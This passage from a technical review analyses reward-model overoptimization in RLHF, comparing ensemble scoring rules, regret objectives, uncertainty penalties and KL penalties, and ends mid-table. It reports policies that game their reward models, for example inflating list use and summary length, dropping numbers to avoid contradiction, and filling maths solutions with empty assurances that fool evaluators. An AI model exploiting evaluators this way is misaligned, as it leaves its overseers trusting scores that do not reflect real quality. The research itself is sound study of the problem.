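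A second argument does allow for wrong rankings. DRO's guarantee weakens as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare in the reward model's training data. DRRO's guarantee depends on how much the policy's probabilities differ from those of other plausible policies. If all of these policies write some unfamiliar response 90% of the time, an error in that response's reward affects them equally and creates no regret. DRRO's guarantee is therefore tighter when the policies are similar. But if a plausible policy puts much more probability on some unfamiliar response than the truly best policy does, the difference between them can exceed the best policy's own reliance on such responses, and DRRO's guarantee can be weaker than DRO's.

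WCO and UWO guard against low reward, and they lower a response's score without considering how the alternatives would score under the same ensemble member. In the earlier example with five reward models, response A scored about 2 with every member, while response B scored about 4 with four members and −0.3 with the fifth. WCO always picks A. By the third member's scores, that choice gives up 2.2 units of reward, which is its regret. A rule that minimizes the worst expected regret across members would choose B about 49% of the time, which limits the expected loss to 1.12 units whichever member is right. It would also avoid the zero-point problem because it compares scores only within each member, so adding 5 to all of a member's scores changes no regret. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Coste and colleagues tested such a rule.

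It is also unclear how much of DRRO's result comes from the regret objective, which enters training as a bonus added to the proxy reward. In the hard version, one response in each group of 16 receives the entire bonus, which is 40 by default, much larger than the usual differences in reward. After GRPO standardizes the rewards, that response has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26, so the update mostly teaches the policy to imitate one response per group. The hard version peaked at 1.17, below both PPO and GRPO.

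The soft version, which had the highest peak, spreads the bonus over the group and enlarges it as the policy moves away from the reference. Its formula divides each complete response's probability by the group's total. Taken literally, this makes every bonus in the group proportional to the smallest share. The log-probabilities of 128-token responses can easily differ by 20 nats, a factor of nearly 500 million in probability. Even if the bonus budget had grown to 320, every bonus would then be below 0.0001 for responses whose proxy rewards differ by up to 4 units. Unless the code normalizes the probabilities differently, the bonus would be too small to explain a lead of 0.16 over GRPO.

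### Uncertainty without an ensemble

Running several reward models during training takes memory and time, so researchers have looked for less demanding alternatives. Dai and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Ramé and colleagues to average the weights of several reward models into a single model. This can capture some of the benefit of averaging their scores, but a single model produces only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize. Any rise in the peak from weight averaging would therefore not come from pessimism.

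Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, kept the pessimism and dropped the ensemble. A reward model's last layer multiplies a list of features, e, by a list of weights to produce the reward. Zhang and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of that reward as

U = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where the matrix M sums up the features of all responses in the training comparisons, and b sets the level of confidence. Suppose there are two features, and M is 100 for the first, 1 for the second and 0 elsewhere. A response that has only the common first feature gets an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one that has only the rare second feature gets b. The formula assumes that the features themselves are reliable and that the errors lie in the final weights. It would therefore miss a flaw in the features.

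Subtracting U from each response's reward would be pessimistic in the same way as UWO. Zhang and colleagues object that this assumes the worst about every response separately, even when no single reward model could be that wrong about all of them at once. Consider two equally likely responses with features (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each has an uncertainty of about b, so the average penalty is also about b. But an error in the second weight that overrates one response underrates the other by the same amount. Their method, AdvPO, makes the adversary choose one set of weights for all responses. The penalty then depends on the average of the two feature lists, (1, 0), and falls to 0.1b.

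AdvPO also subtracts the reward of a set of reference responses, such as good human answers, calculated with the adversary's weights. The penalty then depends only on how the policy's average features differ from those of the reference responses:

penalty = b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g = average e of the policy − average e of the reference responses

This is close to a regret objective, but it compares the policy with a fixed set of reference responses instead of the best possible policy. Errors that affect the policy and the reference responses equally cancel out, so the policy is not penalized for features that good answers also have. Unlike the regret-robust method, AdvPO includes a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues report that AdvPO improved on standard PPO and on earlier uncertainty penalties in human-assisted evaluations of dialogue and summarization. Those evaluations can show that a trained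 policy is better, but not whether the gold-versus-KL curve has a higher peak or a later one.

The following table compares the results of PPO and GRPO training, apart from AdvPO.

| Method and comparison | Peak height | Peak location, in nats | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues: WCO and UWO against the mean and single models | No figures; higher final gold reward | No figures | None |
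| Dai and colleagues: UWO and WCO, four members | No figures; gold reward still declined | No figures | Apparently none |
| Wang and colleagues: UWO against the mean | 6% higher | 33 to 36 | None |
| Wang and colleagues: UWO against PPO | 17% lower | 27 to 36 | None |
| Wang and colleagues: DRO against GRPO | 38% lower | 39 to 33 | None |
| Wang and colleagues: soft DRRO against GRPO | 13% higher | 39 to 32 | None |

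## Errors that every ensemble member shares

WCO and UWO can penalize an error only if it makes the ensemble members disagree. The more of their error the members share, the less these objectives can raise the peak true reward.

### Shared and individual error

Member j's error on a response has two parts:

eⱼ = c + uⱼ

Here c is the shared error and uⱼ is the individual error. Suppose the individual errors are independent of one another and of c, and all have the same variance. Averaging J members leaves c unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by J. Let σ² be the total error variance of one member and ρ the correlation between two members' errors, which here equals the shared fraction of the variance. Then

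Var(mean's error) = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The ensemble is as accurate as a smaller one with independent errors, whose size is

effective size = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five members with ρ = 0.5 have an effective size of 1.67. Adding members can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Afrin and Shihab show that, once the members have a common zero point, the expected variance among their scores is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. This equals the error variance that averaging removes. The table gives both quantities for five members with σ² = 1.

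| Correlation ρ | Effective size | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The last two columns add up to σ², so if the individual accuracy of an ensemble's members stays the same, its members disagree least when averaging reduces error least. At ρ = 0.9, a developer would see very little disagreement, although the mean still has 92% of a single model's error variance.

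### The identification limit

No calculation on the members' scores can separate shared error from gold reward. Afrin and Shihab prove this by writing each score as the gold reward plus an error. Adding any amount h to a response's gold reward and subtracting h from every member's error then leaves all the scores unchanged. In the earlier example, response C's scores fit a gold reward of 4 as well as they fit its actual gold reward of 0. To tell the two apart, a developer needs outside information, such as an exact answer checker or human judgments, or an assumption about the structure of the errors.

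Outside information also contains errors. If a judge stands in for the gold reward, independent noise in its scores with variance τ² adds τ² to every member's apparent error variance and to every covariance between members, so it looks like shared error. With a true error variance of σ² = 1, a true correlation of ρ = 0.25 and τ² = 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.75/1.5 = 0.5, and the effective size of five members appears to be 1.67 instead of 2.5. Afrin and Shihab remove this distortion by using two judges with independent errors, because only the members' real covariance appears in both sets of measurements. The correction worked in simulation. But when they compared two real judges from different model families, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge was a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts.

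Afrin and Shihab also found that a panel of four reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, had an effective size of about 1.5, although noise in the Llama-based judge that supplied the quality scores may have lowered this figure. They compared the panel with one of its DeBERTa members in best-of-32 selection, using responses from two small generators. For the two generators, the panel overstated the quality of its chosen responses by 33% and 46% less than the single model, but the gold reward lost by not choosing the best candidate fell by only 10% and 16%. The single model may have been unusually good or bad, so these figures describe only this comparison.

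### How much selection can lose

Best-of-n looks for the highest score, so it favours responses that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab bound the resulting selection loss, which is the gold reward of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one:

expected loss ≤ 2√(2v ln n)

The chosen response has the highest mean score, so if another candidate has a higher gold reward, the chosen response's error must exceed that candidate's by at least the difference in gold reward. The two errors can differ by no more than the gap between the errors of the most overrated and most underrated candidates. If errors are normally distributed, each of these extremes grows no faster than √(2v ln n), where v is the error variance of the ensemble mean and n is the number of candidates.

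With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the bound is 7.4 for one model, 5.8 for five and 5.3 for an unlimited number. The bound is loose, since the average loss in Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors never exceeded 12% of it.

The theorem assumes that the errors are sub-Gaussian, with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. It also assumes that the candidates come from a fixed distribution on which the errors average zero, apart from an offset common to every response to the prompt. The candidates need not be independent. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided that, given everything the search has already found, each new candidate's error still averages zero and has the same limit on its tails.

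A policy in training can easily violate that condition. Once PPO has trained the policy to write long answers because all five models overrate them, the expected error on its next long answer is positive and may grow with length. The √(ln n) bound then no longer applies. Afrin and Shihab state that their result does not cover training in which this condition fails.

The sub-Gaussian assumption may also fail for best-of-n. At large n, √(ln n) is close to the distance d, so the bound on the loss grows roughly linearly with d. The best-of-n curve fitted by Gao and colleagues contains a −b d² term, which would eventually push the gold reward below what the bound allows, so the curve and the assumption can't both hold at every n.

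### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested what happens when ensemble members have less in common. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

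A pretraining-seed ensemble contains five reward models, each built on a different pretrained model. A fine-tuning-seed ensemble contains five reward models built on the same pretrained model, so they share whatever that model learned in pretraining. Coste and colleagues used fine-tuning-seed ensembles.

The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with the source article. The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model for both summarization tasks and a small PaLM 2 model for the assistant task. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same data as the ensembles, supplied the gold rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2 Large, which was not trained on that data, to compare responses.

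On validation data for the two preference tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 25 models was less than 1 percentage point at every size. Optimization revealed differences between the models that were not visible in their accuracy. When a 3-billion-parameter model selected the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the average score rose by 2.21 according to that model, 1.96 according to reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 according to those with other pretraining seeds. The gain was therefore about 11% smaller when only the fine-tuning seed changed, and 24% smaller when the pretraining seed changed too. The remaining 76% may still include errors that all 25 models share.

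Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean, median, minimum and mean minus one standard deviation. The next table shows how often the gold model preferred the best-of-n response to one from the starting policy, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogues.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean minus SD | Pretraining seeds, minimum |
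|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| Reddit summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

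Using different pretraining seeds raised the win rate of the mean objective in every row, by 1.1 to 3.6 points. Subtracting the standard deviation helped in only one row. With PaLM 2 Large as the judge, single models also did worse than ensembles on both tasks. Pretraining-seed ensembles did better than the other ensembles on summaries, but there was no significant difference between the ensembles on dialogue.

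For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues ran PPO for 20,000 steps at each of several values of β and scored the final policies. The highest gold reward across those values is an estimate of each method's peak. An asterisk marks a maximum that occurred at the smallest β tested, so the true peak may be higher.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean minus SD |
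|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220M | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Reddit summaries, 770M | 1.51 | 1.66 | 2.04* | 2.02* |
| Reddit summaries, 3B | 1.73* | 2.36* | 2.37* | 2.40* |
| Dialogue, 220M | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| Dialogue, 770M | 1.83 | 2.20* | 2.29* | 2.29* |
| Dialogue, 3B | 2.32 | 2.56* | 2.65* | 2.69* |

Pretraining-seed ensembles with mean aggregation reached a higher maximum reward than single models in all six rows. Pessimism changed that maximum by between −0.05 and +0.09. The published rewards have no margins of error, so differences this small may be noise. Averaging and diversity produced larger gains than pessimism did.

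Gold reward still fell when the reward models were small and the KL penalty was weak. On the dialogue task with 220-million-parameter reward models, reducing the KL coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered gold reward from 1.75 to 1.22 when the objective was the mean reward across an ensemble with different pretraining seeds. When the objective was that mean minus the standard deviation, gold reward fell from 1.70 to 0.64.

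The gold model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble members, so it may not have detected some of the overoptimization. An error they share raises both proxy and gold reward, so the gold-versus-KL curve may keep rising after real quality has started to fall. With PaLM 2 Large as the judge, the policies trained with reinforcement learning showed more reward hacking.

### Reward hacks that survived averaging

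Eisenstein and colleagues identified five reward hacks that ensembling didn't prevent. They tracked each one during PPO training against 770-million-parameter reward models, using the mean of a pretraining-seed ensemble and each of its members separately.

In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists and people had chosen and rejected them about equally often. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original posts. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, probably because a summary with fewer specific claims is less likely to contradict its source. Ensembles of either type improved results only slightly on this task.

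The lists are the weakest example of an error shared by every member. Only three of the five policies trained against single members reached about 50%, so the other two members may have rewarded lists less, and taking the minimum might have reduced the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues did not plot these hacks for the conservative rules. The changes in the summaries appeared with every member, so a conservative rule has little disagreement to penalize.

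Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Members tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, where the training comparisons are consistent with different answers. Much further from that boundary, they may all extrapolate the same trend.

### What a shared error does to the curve

Suppose that adding x sentences to a response changes its gold reward by x − x²/8. The gold reward peaks at +2 with four extra sentences and returns to its starting level with eight. Five reward models have learned only that longer answers are better, and add 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1 for each extra sentence. The scores for x extra sentences are then

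mean = x

WCO = 0.9x

UWO with λ = 0.5 = x − 0.004x²

WCO always scores the longer response higher. UWO does so up to 125 extra sentences, well past the point where the gold reward collapses. Within that range, best-of-n picks the same response under all three rules, so its gold-versus-KL curve has the same peak and decline. With a KL penalty, using WCO has the same effect as using the mean with a slightly larger β. UWO would stop at four extra sentences if λ were about 16, but the members' scores provide no basis for choosing that value.

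Once the policy has found an error that every member shares, conservative scoring should therefore neither raise the peak nor stop the later fall. Before then, it can still raise the peak by keeping the policy away from errors made by individual members. According to the earlier formula for a small UWO penalty, the penalty even lowers the peak if the members agree about a reward hack but disagree about unusual good responses.

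### Correlated errors in newer models

Judges built by different companies also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which gives the nine judges an effective size of 2.18 independent judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Adding more judges like these could raise this only to about 2.6, however many were added. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the effective size was 2.0.

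All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and about 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong. A conservative rule that penalizes disagreement would not have penalized these errors. Weighting the judges by accuracy or modelling their individual error rates closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges. Kohli also cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. None of these measurements involved a policy optimized to exploit the judges.

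Pretraining is one source of the correlation. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score single-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference persisted when they trained reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. Five reward models fine-tuned from one base with different seeds would share that base's preference, so disagreement among them would not reveal it. Mixing the bases would expose the difference, but would not show which preference is closer to what people want.

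*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models have a slight but statistically significant tendency to rank responses from their own base model, or its family, higher than other reward models do. If the policy and every ensemble member come from one family, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments with Pythia, the members may therefore share this bias from the start.

Ensembles that take less compute to train often share even more. The reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) are ten output layers on a single frozen Gemma model, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Their disagreement can reveal uncertainty about how to weight the frozen model's features, but all ten inherit any flaw in those features.

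### Whether more diverse ensembles raise the peak

Diversity helps only if the members remain accurate. If five members each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their mean has an error variance of 0.84. Lowering the correlation to 0.4 reduces this to 0.52, but if the more diverse members each have an error variance of 2, the mean's error variance is 1.04. This loss of accuracy may be why the five-encoder ensemble of Wang and colleagues peaked lower than PPO with a single, stronger reward model.

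*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) instead got diversity from the data, by combining reward models trained in successive rounds of feedback. Different ways of combining them produced similar gold rewards. Ensembles and WCO gained the most when the reward models grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters. The most robust approach was to pool the preference data from every round and restart the policy from its original supervised version.

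Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, built diversity into one reward model. They made eight copies of its feed-forward layers, called experts, trained them to specialize on different inputs, and merged their weights into a single model of the original size. In PPO training with β = 0.01, versions that had activated four or six specialized experts per token before merging generally earned more gold reward than four-member ensembles using the mean, WCO or UWO, but their gold reward still declined after its peak. Fu and Xue plot the curves but don't report numerical peak heights, and their gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share the proxies' errors.

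*UMM-RM* also used GPT-4.1 nano to compare the trained policies, which gives an indirect ranking of the ensemble rules. The policy trained with the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons against the mean ensemble's policy and lost 17.6%, and the rest were ties. It won 23.9% and lost 13.7% against UWO, and won 28.3% and lost 11.5% against WCO. The mean ensemble therefore did best of the three against this opponent. Comparisons with the four-expert version gave the same order. The members of these ensembles differed only in their seeds, and each rule correctly predicted which answer people found more helpful only about 55% of the time.

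Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* that a more varied set of judges did not prevent a collapse. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school maths with a variant of GRPO. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. When the model judged its own solutions, accuracy rose, then fell sharply while the reward kept increasing. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

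Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from the Qwen3 model and three frozen evaluators from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy again collapsed late in training because the policy found phrases that most evaluators accepted. They did not test the minimum or a variance penalty, but averaging logarithms is already somewhat pessimistic. If three evaluators give a solution a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 0.1%, the average log-probability corresponds to about 18%, while the ordinary average is 74%. Averaging logarithms no longer lowers the reward this way once the fourth evaluator also accepts the solution.

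Giving the evaluator correct answers worked better than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. A phrase that misleads the evaluator on most problems is less useful to the policy if it fails on the few where the prompt includes the correct answer.

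## Combining an uncertainty penalty with a KL penalty

A KL penalty doesn't depend on disagreement within the ensemble, so it can restrain a policy even when every member overrates the same responses. It also keeps the policy away from good responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Whether it is worth adding to a conservative score depends on how the two penalties interact.

### What each penalty controls

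If training maximizes the UWO score minus β times the KL divergence, the optimal policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( (mean − λ · variance)/β )

Each extra unit of variance among the reward models' scores cancels λ units of mean reward, so raising λ moves probability from responses the models disagree on to responses they agree on. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the resulting score affects the policy. Raising it pulls every probability back toward the reference policy but leaves the ranking of the scores unchanged.

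A small λ can have a large effect when β is small. At λ = 0.5 and β = 0.01, an extra variance of 0.1 divides a response's weight by e⁵, or about 148. At β = 0.1, the same extra variance divides the weight by only 1.65.

Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary response 90% of the time, a good one 9% and a flawed one 1%, with gold rewards of 0, 2 and −2. All five ensemble members score the first two correctly. Four of them give the flawed response 5 and the fifth gives it 0, so its scores have a mean of 4 and a variance of 4. The reference policy's average gold reward is 0.16, and the table shows the optimal policy's.

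| | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (mean aggregation) | 0.28 | 0.11 | −1.40 | −1.99 |
| λ = 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.18 | −1.43 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 1.37 | 1.60 |
| λ = 1 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 1.68 | 1.99 |

Each row traces one gold-versus-KL curve, and lowering β moves the policy along it. With λ = 0, gold reward peaks at 0.29, about 0.2 nats from the reference. With λ = 0.25, it peaks at 0.55, about 0.9 nats from the reference, so this penalty makes the peak later and higher. When λ is 0.5 or higher, the flawed response no longer outscores the good one, and gold reward never declines. WCO gives the same results as λ = 1 here because the flawed response's lowest score is 0.

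The four rows differ by only 0.13 at β = 2, because a strong KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy whatever the scores are. If all five members had scored the flawed response 4, the variance of its scores would be zero, every row would match the first, and only a large β would limit the policy's shift toward that response.

### Whether a KL penalty changes the curve

In the table, λ determines the curve and β determines the point on it. Gao and colleagues found that β plays the same role in real training. They ran PPO with several KL penalties, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, whichever penalty they used. A larger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier on the same curve, which they compare to early stopping.

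The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but produced no measurable gain in gold reward. PPO also discourages large departures from its own recent policy, which indirectly slows the growth of KL divergence. This restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

If the same holds for a conservative score, the peak height depends on λ but not on β. A developer who can measure gold reward and stop at the peak would then gain nothing from the KL penalty.

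### KL penalties in the 2023 ensemble runs

Coste and colleagues varied the KL penalty β for single reward models and for ensembles, using models with 44 million parameters and 25% label noise. Single models needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop the decline in gold reward, and a penalty that large significantly lowered the final gold reward. The ensemble rules WCO and UWO needed only 0.01, with no notable loss of gold reward. At every penalty tested, both rules matched or beat the average single model's final gold reward, and their lead was clearest at small penalties.

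Rescaling alone cannot explain this 20-fold difference. The conservative rules would have to shrink score differences to 5% of their original size, but taking the minimum of five scores shrinks them far less. With independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance as the gold reward, WCO's scores have about 85% of a single model's spread.

Early stopping explains the single-model results less well. Coste and colleagues got their best final gold reward from single models at β = 0.01, even though preventing the decline required β = 0.2. If the penalty had only stopped the policy earlier on a fixed curve, β = 0.1 should have ended the runs closer to the peak than β = 0.01, and therefore at a higher gold reward. The KL penalty may have lowered the whole curve in their setup. The result could also come from averaging five reward models, because some were overoptimized much less than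 others and a strong penalty would have lowered their final gold reward more.

Coste and colleagues suggest that λ may not need tuning, because it had little effect on final gold reward over most of the range they tried. The example above shows how the effect could be this small even when the penalty matters. At β = 1, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.61 to the gold reward, but raising it further to 1 adds only 0.11.

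### A flat line after 10,000 steps

Coste and colleagues extended PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with β = 0.01 and 25% label noise, and the ensembles' gold reward remained stable. They conclude that ensembling removes the need for early stopping, and that performance would seemingly stay close to optimal however far optimization went.

The number of steps does not show how far the policy moved, and Coste and colleagues do not state the KL divergence it reached. The earlier idealized model of training, in which each update multiplies a response's probability by exp(η · score), shows why this matters. With a KL penalty, the policy after t updates is

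π_t(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( k_t · score(x, y) ), with k_t = (1 − (1 − ηβ)ᵗ)/β

The multiplier k_t approaches 1/β, its value at the optimum, over roughly 1/(ηβ) steps. For normally distributed scores, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of k_t. Between steps 3,000 and 10,000, the KL divergence grows by only a third if 1/(ηβ) is 1,500 steps, but becomes almost nine times as large if 1/(ηβ) is 30,000 steps.

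A flat line would be almost no evidence against a nearby peak in the first case, but strong evidence in the second. The PPO settings that Coste and colleagues list also reduce the learning rate during training, from 10⁻⁶ toward 10⁻⁷, which would make the policy change even more slowly in the late steps. The run shows that this combination can train for 10,000 steps without a collapse, which is useful to a developer who cannot measure gold reward, but the gold-versus-KL curve may still have a later peak.

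### Setting lambda from beta

Hahami and colleagues propose the coefficient from their pessimistic-reward formula, λ = 1/(2β), as a default, which removes λ as a separate choice. Substituting it into the joint optimum gives

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( mean/β − variance/(2β²) )

Halving β now doubles the weight on the mean but quadruples the weight on the variance. In the table above, the rule gives λ = 0.25 at β = 2, λ = 0.5 at β = 1 and λ = 1 at β = 0.5. Gold reward rises from 0.34 to 1.68 across these three settings.

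At the values of β common in training, the rule becomes extreme. For β = 0.01 it gives λ = 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.5. Response B in the earlier five-model example has a mean of 3.1 and a variance of 2.9, so its UWO score would be

3.1 − 50 · 2.9 = −141.9

although the lowest score from any member is −0.3. The exact pessimistic reward at β = 0.01 is −0.28.

Such a large λ also penalizes responses that the members almost agree on. Suppose the good response in the three-response example has a variance of 0.1 instead of zero. Its score under the rule is 2 − 0.05/β, which is below the ordinary response's score of 0 when β is below 0.025. At β = 0.01 its score is −3, so the policy almost always produces the ordinary response. Gold reward then falls to about 0, below the reference policy's 0.16, even though the good response's mean score is correct. The exact formula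 avoids this failure because five scores with that mean and variance cannot include one below 1.37.

Coste and colleagues used β = 0.01 and λ = 0.5 on the same scores, whereas the rule gives λ = 50. Reward scale does not explain this gap. If every score doubles, β must also double to give the same policy. The rule then halves λ, which keeps the two penalties in proportion.

Poorly calibrated variance could justify a different λ, but reducing λ from 50 to 0.5 would make sense only if the ensemble overstated the true variance by a factor of 100. Offsets between members can inflate the measured variance, while shared errors lower it. With five members and an error correlation of 0.75, expected disagreement is only a fifth of a member's error variance, so the rule would give a λ of 250. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may compensate for miscalibration, and that calibration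 becomes essential once β determines λ. They recommend training reward models on graded preferences, because ordinary comparison labels don't distinguish a 51% preference from a 99% preference.

A simpler explanation is that the imagined adversary in their formula should not face the same penalty per nat as the policy, and Hahami and colleagues allow the two penalties to differ. If the adversary's penalty is cβ per nat, the rule becomes λ = 1/(2cβ). With β = 0.01, the values of λ that Coste and colleagues used correspond to c between 100 and 500. The theory does not determine c, so a developer still has to choose how pessimistic to be.

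### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL penalty limits how much proxy reward a policy can gain from rare responses only if extreme rewards are rare enough. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. If the gold reward is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the reference.

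Their proof makes extremely high-scoring responses slightly more common. Suppose the reference policy's chance of a reward above t is t⁻³ for large t. A policy that raises the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% gains about 10 units of proxy reward or more, at a cost of

0.01 · ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · ln 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats

If rewards above one million are given a probability of 1 in 100,000, the expected reward rises by at least as much, and the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. No fixed β can make such a policy unattractive. When rewards are normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats can raise the expected reward by at most 0.55 standard deviations.

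Conservative scoring helps if the heavy-tailed errors belong to individual ensemble members. Under UWO with λ = 0.5, if one member overrates a response by t and the other four agree, the mean rises by 0.2t and the variance by 0.16t². The score rises by at most 0.125 and falls below its correct value once t exceeds 2.5. WCO ignores the error unless all five members overrate the response. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it by more than t with probability t⁻¹⁵, and the policy aiming above 1,000 now has a KL divergence of 0.98 nats. But t⁻¹⁵ is still heavy-tailed, so the policy can lower the KL divergence again by aiming for even rarer responses. Neither rule limits a heavy-tailed error that all members share.

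Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that gold reward has no upper limit, the error is independent of it, and both are light-tailed. They show that independence is essential with counterexamples. In one, gold reward has a standard normal distribution, and the error has a variance of 4 for responses whose gold reward is within one unit of average and is zero for all others. Extreme proxy scores then come from these near-average responses, so demanding a higher score never leads to outstanding ones. Kwa and colleagues put the limiting gold reward at 0, although a direct calculation gives 1.

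An ensemble can fix the problem in this example. Averaging five members with independent errors reduces the error variance from 4 to 0.8, which is below the gold reward's variance of 1. The most extreme scores then come from the best responses. This works only if the correlation between members' errors is below about 0.06.

Kwa and colleagues then tested the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, but its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched adversarially for high-scoring token sequences. Llama was extremely unlikely to write the best of these, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 units of reward.

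These reward models therefore appear to be light-tailed, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Since Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization anyway, Kwa and colleagues suspect that reward errors depend on response quality. They also point out that training need not find the low-KL policies in their theorem, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem. Hahami and colleagues later suggested that ensembles with heavy-tailed reward distributions average only the lowest few per cent of a response's possible rewards, because the exponential average in their own formula becomes unstable for such distributions.

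### A pessimistic reward without a KL penalty

Even with light-tailed errors, a KL penalty may exclude good policies simply because they are far from the reference. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that a sufficiently pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and continues training it to minimize

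(average reward of best-of-n responses − average reward of reference responses) + w · prediction loss

The reward model itself selects the best-of-n responses. The first part of the objective lowers the model's scores for the responses it currently scores highest. The second part, with weight w, keeps the model consistent with the human comparisons, so it cannot lower scores that the data support. PET needs only one reward model, and its pessimism does not come from disagreement between models.

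Xu and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether each policy's summaries were better than human-written ones. The starting policy's summaries won 25.6% of the time.

| PPO run | Win rate | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, with KL penalty | 40.2% | 9.2 |
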